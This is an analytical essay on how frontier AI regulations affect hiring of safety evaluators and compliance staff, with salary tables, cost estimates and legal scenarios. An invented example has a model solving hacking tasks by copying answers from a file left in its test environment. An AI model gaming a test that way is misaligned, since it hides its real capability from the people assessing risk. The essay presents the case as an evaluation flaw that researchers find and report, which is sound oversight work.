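Comparing jobs at the same company is more useful. The table below adds four OpenAI posts to those already described. The *GRC Program Manager, Product and Customer Trust* checks that internal controls support the company's public claims about security and compliance. The *Red Team Specialist* does cyber testing. The *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) and the *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* work in the team that prepares for severe risks, where the cybersecurity researcher mainly builds safeguards.

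| OpenAI post | Kind of work | Annual salary, before equity |
|---|---|---|
| Program Manager, Safety | Mixed | $162,000–240,000 |
| Program Manager, Product Lifecycle Assurance | Compliance | $216,000–240,000 |
| GRC Program Manager, Product and Customer Trust | Compliance | $216,000–252,000 |
| Red Team Specialist, Cyber | Testing | $198,000–320,000 |
| Model Policy, Frontier Cyber Risk | Mixed | $207,000–295,000 |
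| Researcher, Preparedness | Research | $310,000–460,000 |
| Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks | Research on safeguards | $380,000–500,000 |

The two researchers earn far more than the compliance staff, whose pay range overlaps with the cyber tester's. OpenAI seems to pay extra for machine learning research skills, which product teams also want, rather than for testing itself. A tester who cares mainly about money would gain little by avoiding compliance work.

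### An example: a surprising score three weeks before release

In this invented example, a developer has promised in its framework to test each new model on 40 hacking tasks and to add safeguards if the model solves at least half. The previous model solved 12. With 15 working days left before release, the new one solves 24, or 60%.

The researcher reads the transcripts and finds that the model passed six of the tasks by copying the answers from a file that an engineer had left in the test environment. Two of the 16 failures were also false, because the software crashed before the model could finish.

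The six leaked answers make the score hard to interpret. If the company counts them as successes, the score is 60%. If it removes those tasks, the model solved 18 of 34, or 53%. If it counts them as failures, the score drops to 18 of 40, or 45%, which is below the threshold. None of these figures shows how the model would have done without the leaked file, so the researcher wants to repair the eight faulty tasks and run them again.

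The compliance officer worries that if the company reruns a test after an inconvenient result, an inspector might suspect it of repeating the test until it got a lower score. The suspicion would be reasonable, because chance can change the outcome. If a model has a 55% chance of solving each task, it will score below 50% on about 21% of runs. A company that ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score would have about a 51% chance of getting under the threshold (1 − 0.79^3 ≈ 0.51).

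They agree on rules before anyone starts the rerun. The researcher will repair only the eight tasks, give the model the same tools and number of attempts as before, and keep the original logs. The company will report both results. The rules need to cover the crashes as well as the leaked answers, because a team that looks for faults only when a score is too high will end up with scores that are too low.

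On the rerun, the model solves three of the six leaked tasks and one of the two that crashed. Its final score is 22 out of 40, or 55%, still above the threshold.

| Working days left | Researcher | Programme manager | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–13 | Reports the score, reads the transcripts and finds the faults | Marks cyber risk as unresolved and warns the safeguards team | Checks what the framework requires and has the logs preserved |
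| 12–10 | Repairs the tasks and reruns them | Arranges computing time and a date for the release decision | Agrees the rules for the rerun and records the reasons |
| 9–5 | Studies what the result means for real attacks | Coordinates the engineers who add safeguards | Works with lawyers on the reports for regulators |
| 4–1 | Tests the safeguards and corrects the technical text | Takes the remaining options to the executives who decide | Compares the final text with the evidence |

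The two may still disagree about what the score means. OpenAI expects its cyber testers to distinguish a bad benchmark result from behaviour that creates real danger, considering how reliable an attack is and what attackers can already do without the model. The researcher might conclude that the 40 tasks are too easy and that the model would fail against a defended network. Even if that is correct, the framework requires safeguards at 50%, and the company would have to publish and justify a change to it before using a different threshold.

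The researcher and the compliance officer may also disagree about what to put in writing. Suppose the researcher first tells colleagues in a message that the model "smashed" the cyber threshold. A cautious lawyer might ask staff to discuss such results by phone instead. The compliance officer should resist this, because a missing record would be harder to defend than a badly worded one. The EU Model Report must include all evaluation results that help explain the risks, and SB 53 prohibits the company from misleading the public about those risks.

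When they draft the system card, the researcher wants to describe the leaked file so that other evaluators can avoid the same mistake. The compliance officer wants a short account in which evidence supports every claim. OpenAI's GRC notice lists a similar skill, knowing what the company "should not" claim externally, though that post deals mainly with security and customer data. A reasonable compromise is to publish both scores, explain the fault, and leave out details that would help people cheat on the test.

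The researcher and the compliance officer could both favor a delay. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for an evaluation, and only 15 remain. The developer can argue that most of the necessary time was already spent on the original test. That argument gets weaker if engineers have to build new safeguards and testers have to attack them, or if an outside evaluator has to start again. The researcher would like more time to do better work, and the compliance officer can explain to executives why a rushed release would be hard to defend.

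### Does compliance draw people and attention away from research?

Holden Karnofsky led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that strict safety commitments can take safety-minded employees away from more important work, because those employees often do much of the work that the commitments create. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

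Karnofsky gives an example from security. Anthropic's policy led it to concentrate on a few measures, particularly limits on how much data can leave its network, which make it harder to steal a model. He thinks this was a fairly good use of effort, but fears that Anthropic may have neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

This is good evidence that written commitments can distort priorities, because Karnofsky saw it happen. However, the policy was voluntary, and Karnofsky had spent about a year arguing for loosening it. A legal duty could be worse, because a company can't drop it if it turns out to be a mistake. It could also be less of a burden, because SB 53 lets companies choose most of their own commitments.

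Once a company has promised to use a particular test, replacing it takes paperwork, so evaluators may keep running a test that is no longer useful. Tests can lose their usefulness quickly. METR wrote in its notice that its best-known measure, which estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, was close to saturation, the point at which the best models do so well that a test can no longer separate them. It was working on a replacement. A developer that had named the old version in its framework would have to revise the framework or keep running a test that revealed little.

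Legal caution could do more damage than paperwork. An exploratory test may reveal a danger that the company must then report or reduce, which gives a nervous executive a reason not to approve the test. Under Anthropic's old policy, Karnofsky experienced the incentive that Williams and Freund described. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked certain abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. The pause or slowdown at stake would also have cost Anthropic far more than a $1 million fine.

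The EU Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art evaluations and allow open-ended testing. A company that kept using an outdated test to avoid paperwork would therefore break its commitments. A developer covered only by the American laws has no such duty and could comply using a short list of old tests.

Commitments can also protect research. Karnofsky says Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get dangerous information from a model, largely because the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks. Deploying the filters required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

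Even writing the reports had some value. When Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky worked on a report explaining why they met the company's standard. Gathering the information in one place helped staff see where the safeguards were weakest. Later, when someone proposed changing the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the change would have to be explained in the next update. A report that nobody intends to use would not have this effect, so its value depends largely on whether staff are trying to understand the risk or just to complete a form.

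A legal duty can also help evaluators get money, time and access. A researcher who wants more computing power to repeat a test competes with product teams that can promise revenue. If the company has to show the AI Office that its evaluators had adequate resources, the researcher has a stronger case for getting that computing power, and for getting a version of the model without safeguards, which a security team might otherwise be reluctant to share.

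### How much time and how many people

Compliance probably takes up only a modest share of researchers' time, at least at a large developer. Suppose ten evaluators each work 220 days a year. If together they spend 20 days explaining results after each of four releases and another 30 days helping auditors, compliance takes 110 of their 2,200 days, or 5%. The interruptions would do more harm if they all came in the weeks before a release, when evaluators are busiest.

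Companies can reduce the burden by hiring someone else to do the coordination. The midpoint of OpenAI's advertised pay range is $201,000 a year for a safety programme manager and $440,000 for a frontier cybersecurity researcher. Hiring the manager would therefore pay for itself by saving slightly under half of one researcher's time, as long as the manager doesn't create extra paperwork for researchers.

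The notices also suggest that employers filling the two kinds of job seldom compete for the same applicants. Anthropic wants its compliance officer to have worked in a regulated industry, while Google wants experience with large AI models. Competition is more likely for jobs that combine the two kinds of work. A penetration tester who joins OpenAI to write cyber policy is unavailable to test models, and few people may have the necessary skills.

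METR, an outside evaluator, wrote that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed needed for "concrete, codified roles in regulatory frameworks", but that it wants to be able to. If regulators came to rely on its tests, METR would have to hire more people or shift effort from inventing new tests to repeating existing ones dependably. It was advertising for an additional person to run evaluations while expanding its research into new areas, such as whether humans can monitor what models are doing, which looks more like growth than a retreat from research.

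### Movement between the roles

Karnofsky's career is one of the clearer public examples of movement towards compliance work. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, later advised Anthropic on carrying out its policy, and joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on that policy. Karnofsky moved from designing standards to applying them inside a company, but this does not show that the laws are turning researchers into compliance officers.

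Researchers can also take on compliance work without changing jobs. In a May 2025 job notice, Anthropic sought a research engineer for the Frontier Red Team to build "gold standard" evaluations for catastrophic risks, and described this work as central to implementing its Responsible Scaling Policy. The EU duties did not apply until that August, so research and compliance work overlapped before the laws took effect. A researcher whose reports now also go to a regulator may not appear in counts of compliance hires.

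People also disagree about whether evaluations have drawn talent away from other safety research. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter guessed that around 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into plans based on evaluations and conditional safety commitments. Another thought this estimate was too high. A commenter involved in METR's hiring replied that only about two or three of its current employees had come from full-time technical safety jobs, and that METR tries not to pull people away from other good work.

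The critic then named 14 METR employees who had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably have done similar work anyway. The METR commenter replied that many of them had not held full-time technical safety jobs before. One, for example, had come straight from an undergraduate degree and another from a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Both sides could be right, because METR may have recruited people who would have entered safety research later. But the dispute is about evaluations as a whole, so it is weak evidence on whether compliance work takes people away from evaluations.

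In late 2025 Apollo advertised for its first Legal and Compliance Manager, who would build its legal and compliance functions for the UK, the US and the EU. It wanted someone with legal experience, so it did not plan to give the work to one of its evaluators.

Moving from research to compliance is probably easier than moving back. An evaluator who becomes a programme manager already understands the tests and can learn the legal requirements on the job. After several years, that person may have no recent publications and little experience with the newest models, which would make it harder to get a post like the one at Google DeepMind. A compliance officer from a bank would find it even harder, because Google requires five years of work with deep learning or large models. Companies that want to keep good evaluators in mixed posts may therefore need to give them some time for research.

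## How much hiring the rules have caused

The evidence suggests that the rules have had a small effect on hiring so far, probably adding fewer than 100 posts at developers, most of them in compliance. Any estimate has to rely on job notices, cost studies and comparisons with older laws, because nobody can observe whom developers would have hired without the rules.

### Other reasons to hire

The large developers already had evaluation teams when the laws passed. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law, and said the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that many frontier developers already followed. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. A company that supports a bill has an interest in making it look easy to comply with, but the bill's history also suggests that legislators stayed close to existing practice.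 According to CSIS, they added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. That duty would probably have caused more hiring than anything left in the law.

Anthropic also argued that without SB 53, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. If so, the law may preserve jobs without adding any. Suppose a developer has 20 evaluators before and after the law, but would have cut the team to 12 without it. The law would then have preserved eight jobs, although a before-and-after count would show no change. Such cuts are plausible, since several companies have already weakened voluntary pledges to pause development.

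More capable models also need more testing, whatever the law requires. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered a mandatory government review of such models, but in June settled for a voluntary framework for access before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, also agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers need technical staff to support these tests, which none of the four frontier AI laws requires.

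Some compliance work comes from other kinds of regulation. On 12 June the federal government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. Anthropic would have needed lawyers and identity checks to carry out that order even without SB 53.

Security incidents may also explain some of the hiring. Last summer's hacks gave OpenAI and Anthropic good reason to hire people who isolate models during tests and investigate what went wrong. The same people can answer questions from the AI Office, so a company might describe a job as regulatory even if it created the job because of a hack.

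Business customers can also create demand for compliance staff. A bank that buys an AI service often asks for evidence of the supplier's security and controls, because the bank has its own regulators. Anthropic has announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services to build products for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector, who are likely to ask for much of the evidence that a compliance team keeps.

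A company preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange also needs stronger internal controls. US securities law requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and the New York Stock Exchange requires an internal audit function. A head of internal audit hired for a listing could also take on the assurance role in the EU Code, so the Code might change that person's duties without creating the job.

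### What hiring patterns can show

Four comparisons could help separate the effect of the rules from these other causes. The public evidence for each is thin.

| Comparison | Expected pattern if the rules cause hiring | Public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | More new posts around August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026 | Anthropic advertised for evaluators before the EU duties began; a copy of its compliance officer notice appeared ten days after EU enforcement began | Major security incidents became public in the same weeks |
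| Job notices that cite a law | Duties refer to specific regulations | Anthropic's compliance officer notice does; its cyber research notice does not | Employers can leave out a legal reason or add one to an existing job |
| Posts in EU cities | More compliance and evaluation posts near EU regulators | Anthropic's compliance officer is to work in Dublin | Companies also need European staff for sales and privacy law |
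| Signatories and non-signatories | More evaluation staff at companies that signed the Code | Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which signed the safety chapter | Meta is the only large American developer that declined, and the AI Act binds it anyway |

The second comparison gives the clearest result. Anthropic's compliance officer would run a programme for frontier AI regulation, so the company probably wouldn't want that particular job without the regulation. The research notices are harder to interpret, because a manager who gets funding for an evaluator by citing the EU Code might still write a notice about interesting research to attract applicants.

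Timing would be more informative with a full record of hiring at each developer. An analyst would need to allow for company growth, because a company that doubles in size tends to need more staff of every kind. If such a company went from four compliance staff to ten, growth alone would explain four of the six additions. The analyst could also compare compliance posts with security posts. If both rose equally fast after August 2026, the hacks would be at least as good an explanation as the start of EU enforcement.

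Comparing signatories with non-signatories measures only the effect of the Code, so if Meta employed as many evaluators as OpenAI, that would not show that EU law had no effect. Because Meta is the only large non-signatory, any difference could also be due to its products, its finances or the abilities of its models.

Job advertisements can exaggerate hiring because employers renew them and job sites copy them. If three sites each repost one vacancy every month for six months, a search will find 18 notices for one job. An analyst should match notices by the employer's reference number, location and text before counting them. A notice that stays up for months may also mean that the employer cannot find anyone. Counting notices can also understate hiring, since Google DeepMind sought two researchers with a single notice.

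### Estimates in hours

Another approach is to estimate how much labour a law requires. While New York's RAISE Act was still a bill, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked leading language models to read it and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

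A full-time job at 40 hours a week is 2,080 hours a year, so the first-year estimate equals about 0.5 to 1.4 full-time posts, and the estimate for later years equals about 0.1 to 0.8. If holidays and other absences reduce the working year to 220 eight-hour days, the first-year range becomes 0.6 to 1.6 posts.

Rinehart opposed the bill and presented these figures as evidence of a burden. One employee is a very small burden for a company that spends $100 million or more to train a model. The amended law also requires less of developers than the bill did, and developers that already comply with SB 53 should need even fewer hours.

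The method is weak because it relies on language models' estimates rather than records of people's work. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) had earlier tried it on rules that came with official estimates. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and compared their answers with the government's figures.

One of these rules is a useful comparison for SB 53's quarterly summaries. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to it every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The Bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if it covered 15.

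| Estimate | Source of the figure | Hours per company per year | Full-time posts at 2,080 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE bill, first year | Language models | 1,070–2,810 | 0.5–1.4 |
| RAISE bill, later years | Language models | 280–1,600 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Federal reporting rule, 15 companies | Commerce Department | 333 | 0.2 |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | Language models | 280–1,140 | 0.1–0.5 |

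Rinehart's results don't quite support his conclusion that official figures were probably too low, which he based on the language models consistently predicting much higher costs. For the first year of the federal rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure, Grok's was slightly above it, and only Claude's was much higher. For risk assessments under California's privacy rules, the official estimate was 120 hours in the first year. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 included the official figure. Without records of the hours companies actually worked, there is no way to tell which estimate was closest.

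Official estimates aren't reliable either. Three trade associations told the Commerce Department that the official estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office. It covered 200 official estimates of paperwork burdens and found large errors, including one estimate that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high. Agencies often based their estimates on an analyst's personal judgement.

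Wage assumptions can understate the cost. California's official assessment of its privacy rules used a blended wage of $56.40 an hour for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. At that rate, even 2,810 hours would cost about $158,000. Anthropic's compliance officer would earn at least $230,000 in salary alone.

### Why the hours leave out most of the testing

Paperwork estimates usually count the time spent collecting information, writing it up and sending it. They leave out the tests themselves, which are treated as part of the company's ordinary business. Rinehart's figures for the RAISE bill were meant to cover the whole bill, including testing procedures, but they are too low to include much testing.

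In the earlier example, testing one flagship model for cyber risk took 140 person-days, or 1,120 hours. Testing for four risks of similar difficulty would take 4,480 hours, more than the highest first-year estimate for the RAISE bill. A developer that released four such models a year would need about 17,900 hours, or ten people working 220 days each.

Economists deal with this by estimating how much of the work a company would do anyway, which they call business as usual. If the developer in the example would have done 80% of its testing without any law, the rules would account for two of the ten evaluators, compared with five if it would have done 50%. Developers published test results before 2025, so the higher share seems more realistic for cyber and biological risks. The rules probably account for more of the work on manipulation, which appears in Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal frameworks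 but not their voluntary ones.

A dispute over the cost of the EU AI Act shows how easily people overlook the work companies would do without the rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the European Commission expected its draft law to add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, while a study for the Commission put the figure at up to 17%. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on that study, had already objected to how others used it. The 17% applied only to companies that met none of the requirements in their normal business, and those with good existing practices would pay less. The figure also concerns high-risk systems, which have different duties from general-purpose models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites it as the possible cost for "an AI system".

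The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a general-purpose model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. For a $1 billion model, that would be $700,000 to $13.4 million, enough to employ about three to 54 people for a year at $250,000 each. The lower end is more plausible for such an expensive model, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't rise with the cost of training.

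The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, used the estimate to argue for stricter rules. It based the estimate on the European Parliament's draft of the Act, well before the Code of Practice. Still, it described its assumptions as very conservative, and its conclusion that the costs are negligible for developers is compatible with Rinehart's figures. The Future Society and Rinehart, who opposes regulation, disagree mainly about whether the work is worth doing.

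### Precedents in privacy and finance

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers many more employers than frontier AI rules do. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. These include public authorities and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale.

In 2016 the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the professional body for data protection officers, predicted that Europe and the United States would need at least 28,000 of them. In 2019 it collected registration figures from several national authorities, extrapolated to the rest of Europe, and estimated that about 500,000 organisations had registered an officer.

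The second number is almost 18 times the first, but it is a count of organisations, not people. A consultant can serve as the data protection officer for dozens of small companies, and an existing lawyer can take the title while keeping their old job. The GDPR clearly created a profession, but the registrations don't show how many full-time jobs it created. A count of the risk executives named under the EU Code would have the same problem.

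A second precedent covers US companies in general, including banks. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of a company's wage bill pays for regulatory work, even when the people who do it have other job titles. It combines data on the occupations and wages at individual workplaces with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. For 2002 to 2014, the average share was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly regulatory work was defined.

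At those rates, a developer with 5,000 employees on similar pay would have the equivalent of 65 to 165 people working on regulation of every kind. Most of their time would go to tax, employment, privacy, export and securities law, and the frontier AI rules might account for five or ten of those people. In the study, the share of work devoted to compliance was highest at around 500 employees and lower in larger workplaces, where companies can spread fixed costs over more people. A mid-sized developer just above the EU's computing threshold may therefore devote a larger share of its staff to compliance than Google does.

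Both comparisons are weak mainly because frontier AI rules cover far fewer employers. The GDPR affects organisations in every industry, whereas the Code's drafters expected about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic risk duties. If all 15 appointed an officer, that would create 15 posts. The GDPR also requires a specific post, which none of the four frontier AI regimes does. However, frontier AI rules depend more on expensive technical work, because a company has to test a model to show that it is safe to release, whereas it can keep a register of personal data without doing any research.

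### A rough total

These figures allow a guess at the number of jobs. Suppose 15 developers have significant duties and five of them are large. If the rules led each large developer to add three to eight compliance staff, and each of the other ten to add up to two, they would create 15 to 60 compliance posts. If each large developer also added two to five evaluators, as in the business-as-usual example, that would be another 10 to 25 posts.

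The result is 25 to 85 posts worldwide. All the inputs are assumptions, and the true number could be well outside this range. It would be lower if companies gave most of the work to existing staff and law firms, and higher if the rules preserved evaluation teams that would otherwise have shrunk. The estimate excludes regulators, contractors and outside auditors. The AI Office's safety unit alone has about 40 people, so the rules may have led to almost as much hiring by governments as by developers.

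### Could a federal law remove the demand?

The American part of this demand depends on state laws that the federal government has been trying to override for a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts up to the end of November: the executive order of December 2025, a White House framework for legislation in March, and a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to override state law.

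Federal pressure can weaken AI rules even without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, which is separate from the frontier AI laws. In May, before any court had decided the cases, the state replaced the Act with a weaker law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the change removed many safety and testing requirements. A company that had hired staff to meet those requirements would have had less for them to do.

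The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, would replace much of the work it removed. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says it would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

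In their place, large frontier developers would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, register with a new official in the Commerce Department, report incidents and pay for an annual compliance audit. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The bill's definition of a large frontier developer would also include some companies that are exempt from the heavier state duties. It covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, while the states' threshold is $500 million in revenue. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would therefore meet the federal definition but fall below the states' threshold. However, the new official could raise the federal thresholds, which would exempt some companies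 and reduce the demand for staff.

For the largest developers, the bill goes further than Illinois does. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to retain a licensed verification organisation to continuously assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Checking that procedures were followed would not answer that question, so the verifiers would need staff who understand evaluations, and developers would need evaluators to explain their results to the verifiers.

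Under Trahan's revised summary of 19 November, states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast. This arrangement, which lawyers call a floor, would probably create the most compliance work of any version, because companies would have to meet the federal rules and also work out which state provisions survive.

| Outcome in Washington | State laws | Likely effect on developers' staff |
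|---|---|---|
| Congress passes nothing | Stay in force unless courts block them | No immediate change |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Lose most of their frontier duties | One set of rules to follow, but more audits and technical assessment |
| FRONTIER Act as a floor | Stronger provisions survive | More compliance work than now |
| Override without new federal duties | Lose most of their frontier duties | State reporting work disappears; EU work continues |

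*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. A developer defending itself under that duty would want strong evidence from its evaluators.

The House will have a Democratic majority from January, and Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would need to survive a presidential veto. A law that overrides existing AI rules without replacing their duties looks unlikely in that Congress, but so does a very strict law. Developers that are unsure what to expect can hire people whose work also helps them comply with the EU rules, which no American law can remove, and pay outside lawyers for the rest.

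### Automation of compliance work

Software could reduce the demand for evaluation staff even if every law stays in force. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that companies will have little choice but to use it, because AI systems change too quickly for people to keep checking them by hand.

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system that turns legal requirements into 43 automatic checks. Some run before a company deploys an AI system, some determine whether deployment can go ahead, and others keep running afterwards. Each check passes or fails, and the software saves the result with a reference to the relevant article of the EU AI Act.

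For example, a company might approve a financial advice chatbot and later update the documents it searches for answers. The chatbot's error rate could rise from 4% to 9% without any change to the underlying model, so nobody would think to repeat the assessment. The software detects the change to the documents and requires a new assessment.

Paul and Nandy tested the system on two business products, a high-risk advice chatbot and a lower-risk content generator, and compared it with a manual audit by experts. The software found everything the experts had found, including three violations that could lead to penalties, and cut audit labour by about 75%. Two products are a small sample, and the checks mainly cover the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 55 and the Code involve harder questions, such as whether testers brought out a model's full ability.

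The approach would suit much of the work under SB 53. In the earlier example, checking a framework's 60 promises at six releases took 180 days a year, and a 75% reduction would cut that to 45. Someone would still have to translate each promise into a test and choose the numbers. The law might require "appropriate" robustness, for instance, but software needs a pass mark. Paul and Nandy want companies to record and justify every such choice, which would require a lawyer and an evaluator to work together.

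Simpler tools are less convincing. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public tools meant to tell users which duties apply to them. They tested eight questionnaire-based tools on the same six scenarios, including a provider of a general-purpose model, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The reports often restated the law without specifying who should do what, and the tools tended to oversimplify or omit important duties. The researchers concluded that the tools were useful only for early orientation and could give users a false sense of compliance.

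That result is weak evidence of what a frontier developer could do with its own models. Only two of the 12 tools used AI, and the researchers chose the tools from a group they had inspected in September 2025. A current model with access to a company's test logs could probably draft most of a Model Report, compare it with the framework and list the missing evidence. The company would still need a person to check the draft, because a false statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty even if a model wrote it.

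Technical writers and programme managers do much of the work that the rules added, so automated drafting would mostly save their time. A developer that planned a compliance team of eight might manage with four. It could also use the savings to run checks more often, particularly if regulators began to expect it.
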